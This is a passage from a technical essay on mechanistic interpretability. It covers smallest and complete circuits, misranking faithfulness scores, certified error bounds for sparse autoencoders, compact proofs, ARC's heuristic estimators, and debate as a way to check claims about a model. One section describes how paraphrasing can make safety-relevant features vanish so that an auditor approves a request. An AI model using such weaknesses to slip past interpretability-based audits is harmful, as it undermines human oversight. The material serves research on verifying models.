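The two results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, while Mahale also changed the ablation rule, the score and the permitted size. Each combination is a different faithfulness test, and different tests can have different smallest circuits even if each test has only one. Just over half of Mahale's usable circuits come from a score called comprehensiveness, which normally measures the damage from removing a circuit rather than whether the circuit works alone.

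### If the aim is to find the mechanism

Chen and colleagues think researchers should stop presenting a circuit as "the" mechanism and treat it as one valid realisation among many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that anyone who believes a network runs one true algorithm, and wants to recover it, needs evidence that singles it out.

Mahale argues that this matters in practice because European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the system's general logic, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write something incompatible. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement, and the statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement (41% of the total) placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, while the next most common (28%) placed it in late layers. Even the loosest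 standard Mahale considered would require 80% agreement.

On this view, a size certificate supports a claim such as "The smallest faithful circuit has 40 components", which stays true however many circuits tie for smallest. But even a proof that the smallest circuit is unique would not show that the model uses it. In the earlier example, where one attention head can do the work of a chain of 40, that head is the only smallest circuit, but the model may still use the chain.

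### If prediction and control are enough

Méloux and colleagues also describe a pragmatic position that accepts several incompatible explanations as long as each one lets people predict and control the model. A size certificate is then useful mainly for saving effort, because researchers who have one know they needn't look for a shorter explanation and can use any of those tied for smallest.

This works better for prediction than for control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input bit into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} tie for the smallest, and each predicts every output. But someone who knows only about {A} and disables A to stop the behaviour will fail, because B still works. They would have to disable both neurons, which together form the smallest blocking set. A certificate about blocking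 sets would therefore be more useful here than one about circuits.

### If more tests can break the tie

The remaining option is to add requirements until only one candidate is left. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state of the network, or to give a causal reason for leaving a component out. Swapping the two neurons leaves the network unchanged, so a preference for small circuits, or any other rule that ignores the neurons' labels, cannot decide between {A} and {B}.

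An extra test can leave only one explanation. Suppose the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1. The model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still outputs 0 because it does not contain A, so {B} is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} passes every test of this kind, so the unique explanation is twice as large as the smallest one under the original test.

Experiments on language models fit this pattern. When Chen and colleagues used a method that only required circuits to pick the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%, and the average size was 320 edges. When the circuits had to match all of the model's output probabilities, the lowest overlap rose to 34% and the average size to 499 edges. An extra test can also rule out an interpretation of a circuit. Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities, since setting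 them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular city.

Adding tests affects the bounds in the same way as moving from a local claim to a global one. The lower bound remains valid, but the upper bound may fail because the circuit that established it might not pass the new tests. A researcher would then need a new certificate.

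In large networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and researchers could choose tests that favour the explanation they prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one. Even a very long list can be easy to describe. If a behaviour has 20 steps and either of two components can perform each step, there are about a million smallest circuits, and "one component from each of these 20 pairs" describes them all. Under a monotone test, the 20 pairs are disjoint blocking sets, which proves that every one of those circuits is as small as possible.

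## Checking that nothing has been left out

A smallest circuit leaves out backup components, which a complete account has to include. A network with four components shows the conflict. Each component adds to a score in favour of the right answer:

- m, the main component, adds 3.
- b, its backup, computes ReLU(3 − m), so it adds 0 while m is working and 3 if someone removes m.
- c and d add 1 each.

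The full network scores 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5. Suppose ablation sets removed components to zero, and a circuit is faithful if its score is within 1 of the full network's. Then {m, c} is faithful because it scores 4. No single component scores more than 3, so {m, c} is a smallest faithful circuit, and adding b would not change its score. But if someone removes m from the full network, b takes over and the score stays at 5.

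GPT-2 small has backups of this kind for its three name-copying heads. Wang and colleagues included eight of them in their circuit and suspect that they come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These backups matter to anyone predicting what the model will do after an intervention, although one could argue that a backup which adds nothing in normal operation does not contribute to the behaviour.

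### The completeness criterion

Wang and colleagues turned this concern into a test. With F again standing for average performance and M for the full model, a circuit C is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every set K of components in C. In other words, the circuit has to match the model when both are intact and also when both have lost the same components. If K is empty, the formula reduces to ordinary faithfulness.

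In the four-component network, {m, c} fails when K = {m}, because the circuit's score falls to 1 while the network's stays at 5. The circuit {m, b, c} scores exactly 1 below the network for every K, because only d is missing. At a tolerance of 1, the smallest faithful circuit therefore has two components and the smallest complete circuit has three. The full network always passes, so completeness alone does not limit a circuit's size.

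One set K with a large difference disproves a claim of completeness, but confirming the claim means checking every K. The 26-head circuit has about 67 million such sets, and each requires measuring both the circuit and the model. At one second per set, this would take about two years. Wang and colleagues instead sampled K by drawing heads at random, removing whole classes of heads with the same function, and building K greedily, one head at a time.

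The first two methods found only small differences. The greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's performance, so the circuit is not complete. The sets it found contained heads from several classes, which made it hard to tell what the circuit lacked. The published pseudocode picks each head by its effect on the circuit alone, so a search that directly maximised the difference between circuit and model might find larger differences.

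As a baseline, Wang and colleagues used a simpler circuit with 13 of the larger circuit's 26 heads and none of the backups. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so anyone looking for the smallest faithful circuit would prefer it. But removing random heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. Adding the other 13 heads made the circuit twice as large and less faithful, but it matched the model better under these two kinds of removal. When a greedy search chose which heads to remove, both circuits did about equally badly.

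Certifying the size of a smallest complete circuit also has a more complex logical form. Even for a single input, deciding whether a small complete circuit exists means deciding whether some small circuit passes for every K. This problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, whereas the same problem for faithful circuits is in NP.

### Searching in both directions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why pruning removes backups. They distinguish components that need all their inputs (AND gates), components that need any one of them (OR gates), and components that add their inputs (ADDER gates). A smallest faithful circuit keeps every connection into the AND and ADDER gates but only one into each OR gate.

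The remedy is to search in the opposite direction as well, starting with everything ablated, restoring connections one at a time, and recording those that bring the behaviour back. This second search finds connections into OR and ADDER gates, so combining the two results should recover connections into all three kinds of gate. Running both searches takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary pruning.

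Combining the two searches can still miss components when gates are nested. Suppose a behaviour needs either both a₁ and a₂ or both b₁ and b₂, and both searches are greedy and test the components in that order. Ordinary pruning removes a₁ and a₂ and returns {b₁, b₂}. In the reverse search, restoring a₁ has no effect, but restoring a₂ then brings the behaviour back. The same happens with b₁ and b₂, so the reverse search returns {a₂, b₂}, and neither search finds a₁.

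Chen, Zhu and colleagues also measure completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking that the behaviour disappears. This takes one test instead of millions, but it establishes only that the circuit is a blocking set. In the four-component network, {m, b} passes because removing it leaves a score of 2, but it omits c and d and is not even faithful.

### Necessary circuits and robustness

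Adolfi and colleagues studied two related questions in the worst case. The first is about "necessary circuits", which they describe as the neurons that all circuits for a behaviour share. Their formal problem is looser, and is to find a set of at most k neurons that includes at least one from every faithful circuit. The members of such a blocking set need not be common to all circuits. For example, {m, b} is a blocking set, but the faithful circuits {m, c} and {b, d} have no component in common.

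Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, both for one input and for all inputs. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest size. If the test is monotone, it is much easier to find the neurons that belong to every faithful circuit. A neuron belongs to all of them exactly when the network fails the test with only that neuron removed, so one test per neuron is enough.

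The second question, circuit robustness, is whether the output stays the same after every removal of at most k neurons from a given list. A single removal that changes the output refutes the claim. Adolfi and colleagues proved that checking robustness for a single input is coNP-complete. For all inputs, they showed only that it is coNP-hard and in Π₂ᵖ. That problem is also coNP-complete, because a counterexample consists of one set of neurons and one input, and can be checked by running the network with and without those neurons.

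The local question is fixed-parameter tractable when the list of suspects is short. In the four-component network, suppose all four components are suspects and the answer is right if the score is at least 4. Checking every removal of one or two components then takes ten runs.

| Removed | Score | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| m | 5 | Yes |
| b | 5 | Yes |
| c | 4 | Yes |
| d | 4 | Yes |
| m, b | 2 | No |
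| m, c | 4 | Yes |
| m, d | 4 | Yes |
| b, c | 4 | Yes |
| b, d | 4 | Yes |
| c, d | 3 | No |

The network is therefore robust to removing any one component but not any two, so someone who tested components one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

With 12 candidate neurons, removing up to three at a time, the check takes 298 runs regardless of the network's size. Testing all the neurons in a thousand-neuron network this way would take about 167 million runs.

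A search for backup components should remove members of the circuit itself, because under a monotone test, removing only components outside a faithful circuit never breaks the behaviour. If a removal breaks the behaviour in the circuit but not in the full model, something outside the circuit has taken over. Wang and colleagues' criterion detects this. For a circuit of 12 components, the criterion involves only 4,096 sets K, so testing a small circuit exhaustively for completeness is feasible.

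A short list of suspects is not enough for checking claims about every input efficiently. The theorem in the appendix to that paper (2025) also requires the number of input bits to be small, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether this particular condition is necessary. Some extra condition is needed unless P = NP, because even with one suspect, checking whether the network without it is globally faithful is coNP-complete.

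### When the score prefers the worse circuit

All of these checks rely on measurements of ablated networks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those measurements can identify the better of two circuits. It compares only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit might do better just by keeping more of the model.

Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score used the KL divergence to measure how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. The behavioural score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts or, in one task about years, how often it gave a valid answer. The behavioural test always used resampling, which means patching from other prompts, while the faithfulness test used resampling, averages or zeros. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the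 one with the better behavioural score had the worse faithfulness score.

The researchers first made circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones, to show that the problem does not depend on a search algorithm. When signals were replaced by resampling, the faithfulness score misranked 4–8% of pairs of circuits in four language-model tasks. In the task about years, the misranking rate rose to 53% when signals were replaced with zeros instead, and the circuit the score preferred was on average 26 percentage points worse.

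They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method produced. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, ACDC prunes connections greedily, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The results below are for the language-model tasks with resampling.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average behavioural loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
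| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Most of the losses behind these rates are small. One point corresponds to one prompt in a hundred, and the two scores come from different prompts, so some of the reversals are probably chance. For comparison, a score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of untied pairs. Large errors are rarer. Across all three kinds of replacement, three common faithfulness scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and the loss was at least five points in 144 of those.

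Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion". The replacement signals can give a circuit inputs unlike those in the intact model, so the circuit may score well only because it tolerates those inputs.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the removed connections. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections, and they counted a repair only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically 17 individual connections.

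This is good evidence that the rankings depend on what surrounds the circuit, but weaker evidence that restoring signals makes rankings more accurate in general. Fifty attempts give many chances to reverse a close ranking, and the experiment covered only misranked pairs, so it does not show how often the same procedure would reverse a correct ranking. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit does not compute itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. The small repairs still suggest where to look for missing parts, because the components that send those 17 signals may belong in a complete explanation.

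### What this does to a size certificate

If a faithfulness score misranks two circuits, a tolerance set between their scores accepts the worse one and rejects the better one.

Suppose a test accepts any circuit with a KL divergence of at most 0.10. One circuit has 40 components and a divergence of 0.08, and gives the model's answer on 90% of prompts. Another has 39 components and a divergence of 0.12, and gives the model's answer on 95% of them. A proof that no circuit with fewer than 40 components passes the test can be correct even though the 39-component circuit matches the model's answers more often. A more rigorous proof would not help, because the problem is in the test's definition of faithfulness.

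Computing bounds under several tests would help. Suppose the smallest faithful circuit has at least 7 components with resampling, 9 with averages and 6 with zeros. Then any circuit that passes at least one of the tests has at least 6 components. If a 10-component circuit passes all three, the minimum is between 6 and 10, whichever test is right. Different tests can still share a fault, as the three scores did in those 1,354 comparisons.

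### Explanations that replace part of the model

Many explanations of language models describe a substitute for part of the model. The substitute may be a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which imitates a perceptron layer using a similarly small set of active features. Researchers then trace circuits among the features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies how well such substitutes hold up when someone rewords a sentence.

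One study compared the 20 strongest features for a word in five small language models before and after changes to the preceding text. Replacing a single word with a synonym left an average of 11 to 18 of the 20 in place, depending on the model and the synonym. Rewording the whole sentence left 5 to 14. In one example about culturing a laboratory sample, all four biology features dropped out of the top eight, so a safety auditor who relied on the features might have approved the request.

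These figures exaggerate the effect of ordinary paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the paraphrases produced, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point that changed the features most. That point may combine values that no actual sentence produces. GPT-2's interpretation may also have changed, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word paraphrases.

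The certified results address the more basic question of how far a substitute can differ from the layer it replaces. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits, to prove that the error in any coordinate is at most δ for every point in the box. A search for bad inputs gave a lower limit on the largest such error. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the typical certified limit was below 1, which is similar to the differences that rewording causes in the model itself. Both limits rose in later layers, so the increase is not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

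Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to make its errors easier to bound reduced the certified limit on those errors by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But the typical limit was still about 50, even though the box typically extended only 0.7 in each direction, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. In very small boxes, retraining nearly tripled the limit, because the autoencoder had become less accurate near the original sentence. Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

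The method handles one layer at a time, so it works on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and one check takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. A proof for a whole model would have to show that every output from one layer's box lies inside the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff have not shown this for any model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small.

A proof that a circuit of 40 features is the smallest therefore applies only to the substitute. A limit on the error at each layer does not yet extend the proof to the model, because someone would first have to work out how much those errors could change the final output after passing through the remaining layers. Ladner and Althoff point out that a small δ does not guarantee completeness either, because a substitute with too few features may never represent an unsafe one. For example, a substitute with a certified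 error limit of 1 could entirely omit a feature that shifts each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates by 0.5. The certified circuit size would not include that feature, even if later layers of the model relied on it.

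## Explanations judged by the proofs they make possible

Certifying that an explanation is the smallest means ruling out every alternative. A less demanding approach compares only the explanations people have proposed, by how much each helps prove something about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights. One explanation beats another if its program proves a higher bound with the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less. Ayonrinde and Jaburi like the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

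The program must give a valid bound for any weights, even if the explanation is wrong, so nobody can improve a score by asserting that the model is accurate.

Two such programs need no explanation of the model. One always outputs 0%, which is a valid but useless lower bound on accuracy. The other finds the exact accuracy by running the model on every input, which usually takes far too much computation. A good explanation makes possible a program that gives a tighter bound than the first and takes less computation than the second.

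### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no perceptron layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to into the output. For the list 3, 17, 40, 41, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the model outputs 41.

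The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16,777,216 lists. A faster proof uses the fact that a one-layer transformer without perceptron layers must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The order of the numbers hardly affects these models, so the proof can assume the worst order each time, which leaves fewer than 200,000 cases. It also reuses intermediate results. The researchers estimate that it needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and it still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

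To go further, the proof must avoid checking every combination of three numbers, so it has to bound parts of the calculation separately. This can make the bound much lower than the true value. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and 0 when the largest number is 50, and 0 and 10 when it is 60. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly on the largest number can move its average for each largest number into the first part, which recovers the correct total of 10. This trick doubled the average bound.

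| Proof | Estimated operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Bound parts separately, moving averages | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Bound parts separately, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Move averages and simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour, if the structure the proof assumes is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores to measure for each of the 64⁴ lists.

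Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding. The table mostly supports this, except for the last row. The proof in that row uses an additional fact, that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. It leaves the fewest values unexplained, but in models this small it takes more computation and proves less than the proof in the third row.

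The quality of the explanation also matters when the proof method stays the same. Among proofs that simplify the attention scores, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose scores were closer to the simplified version. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

### Errors without structure

An explanation never matches a model's weights exactly, and the differences often look like noise. Suppose there are 100 small differences, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they usually add up to about 0.1. But a proof must allow for a total of 1 unless it shows that some of them cancel. Often the only known way to show this is to do the full calculation that the explanation was supposed to avoid.

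Gross and colleagues call these "structureless" errors and consider them the main obstacle to the method. In their transformers, attention scores are the product of several matrices. Simplifying the final product leaves only a small error. Simplifying each matrix first would take less computation, but the worst-case error would be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, even an excellent explanation of a deep network may not lead to a short proof.

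### Two explanations of the same networks

The method is most informative when researchers disagree. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, and so 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had explained such networks by showing that each neuron treats certain groups of reorderings alike. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed explanation of how the neurons work together.

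The explanation implies that a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. An idealised network that followed the explanation exactly would therefore be right on every input or on none, so one run is enough to test it. The program then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right.

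| Basis of the proof | Average time | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2.20 s | 100% |
| The new explanation | 0.75 s | 50.4% |
| The earlier explanation | Not reported | 0% |

The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and about 0% for roughly half, a split that the average obscures. The failed proofs revealed a gap in the researchers' understanding, because many of these networks turned out not to work as the explanation described. For the 55 networks without such a known mismatch, the average bound was 91.7%. An older test, which measures how performance changes when researchers intervene on the network, favoured the earlier explanation even on a network where that explanation could not be correct.

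All the networks have the property that the earlier explanation describes, and the new explanation implies that property, so the 0% bounds do not show that the earlier explanation is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have been too pessimistic about details that the earlier explanation left open. A bound depends on both the explanation and the skill of whoever turned it into a proof, so a bad bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, though a good one is strong evidence for it.

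### From toy tasks towards language models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a perceptron layer. Its networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Each neuron in the layer contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate an integral that is largest for the correct answer. Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, the widths and positions of the rectangles bound the error for all inputs at once.

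For the four groups of neurons in the main network, the program proved that the approximation is off by at most 48–70%, while the real errors were 3–5%. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 100% as informative, although a naive calculation already gives 85%. The typical limit of 40% in other networks that fit the explanation well is a fairer measure of progress. These limits apply to one step of the network's calculation, not to its overall accuracy.

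In all of this work, people had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to automate this with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe many layers. At each layer of the model, the proof multiplies the previous error limit by the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, then adds the layer's own error. If every layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the limits after the first four layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0.

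The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative within single perceptron layers but useless for the whole model. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. This should make proofs easier, but it has not yet produced a useful bound for a complete model.

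Other recent work covers larger models or deeper mechanisms by proving weaker claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that attention mechanisms persist in a neighbourhood around an input, and does so through four layers of a synthetic transformer. Somani proved that the three-edge circuit for closing quotation marks gives the same answer under any sufficiently small change to the final activations. The proof covers infinitely many such changes in a model the size of GPT-2, but only around 1,280 listed prompts. No one appears to have a compact proof of overall accuracy for even a small language model.

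### Why the best known proof may not be the best

Each proof can be plotted on a graph of the computation it requires against the accuracy it proves. Some proofs cannot be ranked against each other. For example, checking the simpler lists proves 95.3% accuracy in about 2²⁵ operations, while bounding the parts separately proves 70.2% in 2²¹. When one proof is better than another, the proof is the certificate, because anyone can run the program and confirm both the number of operations and the bound.

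Showing that no explanation does better would require ruling out every shorter proof of the same bound. Adding more points to the graph cannot do this, just as finding additional faithful circuits cannot show that the smallest one is among them. The question is decidable, unlike the question of which program is shortest, because checking a proof always finishes. But searching all proofs of up to two million steps is infeasible.

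Any claim that a proof requires the least computation would also need to define carefully which computation counts. Consider a program that stores the weights of one particular model, outputs 99.92% if it receives those weights, and outputs 0% otherwise. If that model's accuracy really is 99.92%, the program is always valid and extremely fast, but proving it valid requires the brute-force calculation. Gross and colleagues count only the computation needed to run a program, which is reasonable because the arguments that their programs are valid are short. A search for the proof requiring the least computation would also have to count the work of proving the program valid, because otherwise it would select one that merely stores the answer.

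### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that giving up worst-case guarantees may be the way to handle structureless errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, is pursuing this idea. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes programs called heuristic estimators, which estimate a quantity from whatever arguments people supply. Such a program treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows otherwise. For the 100 errors of 0.01, it would estimate a total of about 0.1. If someone pointed out that all the errors have a common cause, the estimate would rise. Unlike a correct proof, an estimate is always open to revision by new arguments.

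ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how much sampling an explanation could save. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate all three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the rate of catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But the product is correct only if the conditions are independent, which an explanation of the model would have to establish.

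ARC's current hypothesis, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, at most proportional in length to the network, that allows an estimator to predict the network's average output as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined precisely. Roughly, it means that the estimate can't rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network with n input bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, and the only available argument predicts an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ until someone explains why the other outputs are also 1.

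ARC expects many of these explanations, which are not meant to be small or readable, to be as long as the network and just as hard for people to understand. They can also be longer than the system they explain. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that fit in perhaps 200 bits. Explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells.

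So far, the method has worked best on networks with little structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on wide perceptrons with random weights by calculating how each layer transforms the distribution of its inputs. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for such networks. Trained networks contain structure that must be supplied to an estimator, and an ARC researcher acknowledged in 2026 that the organisation did not yet fully understand how to identify and use such structure in even one non-trivial case.

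### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC bases its confidence that explanations exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) restates this principle as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it to an estimator. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

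A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would, and the chance that none did would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have the property for an obvious reason.

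The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The conjecture is much weaker than that because it allows the verifier to make some mistakes.

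The conjecture appears to be open and may stay open for a long time. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof that it does, and the conjecture is true. An unconditional refutation would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A refutation that relied on a cryptographic assumption might be easier. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

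Follow-up work has mostly produced variants of the conjecture. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks but takes no position on whether it is true.

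If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this surprising property has a short explanation that a computer program, the verifier, can check quickly, even if nobody designed the circuit to have the property. ARC thinks the explanation need not be much longer than the circuit. But the conjecture does not show how to find the explanation. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does, which is why ARC hopes to build explanations by watching a network during training. The verifier may also accept some circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance is not proof. Nor does the conjecture help show that an explanation is the shortest.

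The same reasoning could still provide evidence about minimality. If a 13-edge circuit in GPT-2 small is the smallest faithful one, then none of the roughly 10³¹ smaller circuits is faithful. Suppose an estimator gave each of them a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of being faithful. The expected number of faithful ones would be 10⁻⁹, which is a good reason to believe there are none, though not a proof. If the chance were 10⁻²⁰ instead, we would expect about 10¹¹ faithful circuits. Finding none would then be an outrageous coincidence, and by Gowers's principle we should expect a reason for it. But the circuits overlap heavily, so the expected number alone could be very misleading, and no one appears to have built an estimator for this purpose.

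### Help from a stronger party

A checker who cannot search for a smaller circuit may be able to rely on a challenger who can. If a defender makes the local claim that 40 components is the minimum, one faithful circuit of 39 refutes it. The claim therefore becomes more credible when a capable challenger with a strong incentive to find such a circuit does not produce one.

A global claim takes one more step. The challenger names a circuit of 39 components, and the defender replies with an input on which that circuit disagrees with the model. The checker only has to run the circuit and the model on that input. If the defender's claim is true, such an input always exists. If a smaller circuit is faithful on every input, the challenger can name it and the defender has no valid reply. The challenger can also dispute the 40-component circuit by producing an input on which it fails. A similar exchange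 works for the smallest complete circuit, except that the defender replies with a set of components whose removal affects the smaller circuit and the model differently.

The challenger chooses the object for each "for every" in a claim, and the defender chooses the object for each "there is". Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that AI systems could debate each other this way in front of a human judge. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. PSPACE includes NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ.

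Interactive proofs cover the same class with a single helper, the prover, that the checker does not need to trust. To show that no smaller circuit is faithful, the prover claims that the number of such circuits is zero. The checker rewrites this number as a sum of values of a polynomial and asks the prover to justify the sum one variable at a time, picking a random number after each answer. If the claimed total is false, the prover has to keep giving false answers to stay consistent, and the checker almost certainly detects this at the end by evaluating the polynomial at a single point.

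Debate and interactive proofs depend on different assumptions. Debate requires a challenger who can find a smaller circuit if there is one, which is NP-hard even for local claims. If both sides miss the circuit, a false claim wins. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2023 how to reduce the work of an honest debater, but their protocols start from a feasible computation that would settle the question, and no one has such a computation for minimality in general. An interactive proof protects the checker against any prover, however powerful or dishonest. But in the standard protocol, an honest prover must add up terms for every candidate circuit. That might be possible for the 2³⁴ subsets of a 34-neuron digit network, but not for the 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of GPT-2 small's attention heads. Both methods also rely on the checker's faithfulness test, so a flawed test can make either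 verdict wrong.

No one appears to have applied debate or interactive proofs to claims that a circuit is minimal. The closest work may be a later project by Wäldchen and others, who trained an image classifier with two helpers. One selects features that reveal the correct class, and the other selects features that might mislead the classifier. The method guarantees how informative the selected features are, but not that a smaller selection would be insufficient.

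Researchers could start by measuring how good their challengers are. Hadad and colleagues constructed networks in which pruning keeps 1,001 hidden neurons although one is enough. Researchers could test a challenger on many such networks, with the small circuit hidden in different ways. If it finds the circuit in 95% of them, its failure to find a smaller circuit in a trained network of similar size is meaningful evidence that none exists, provided that small circuits are no harder to find in the trained network than in the artificial ones.
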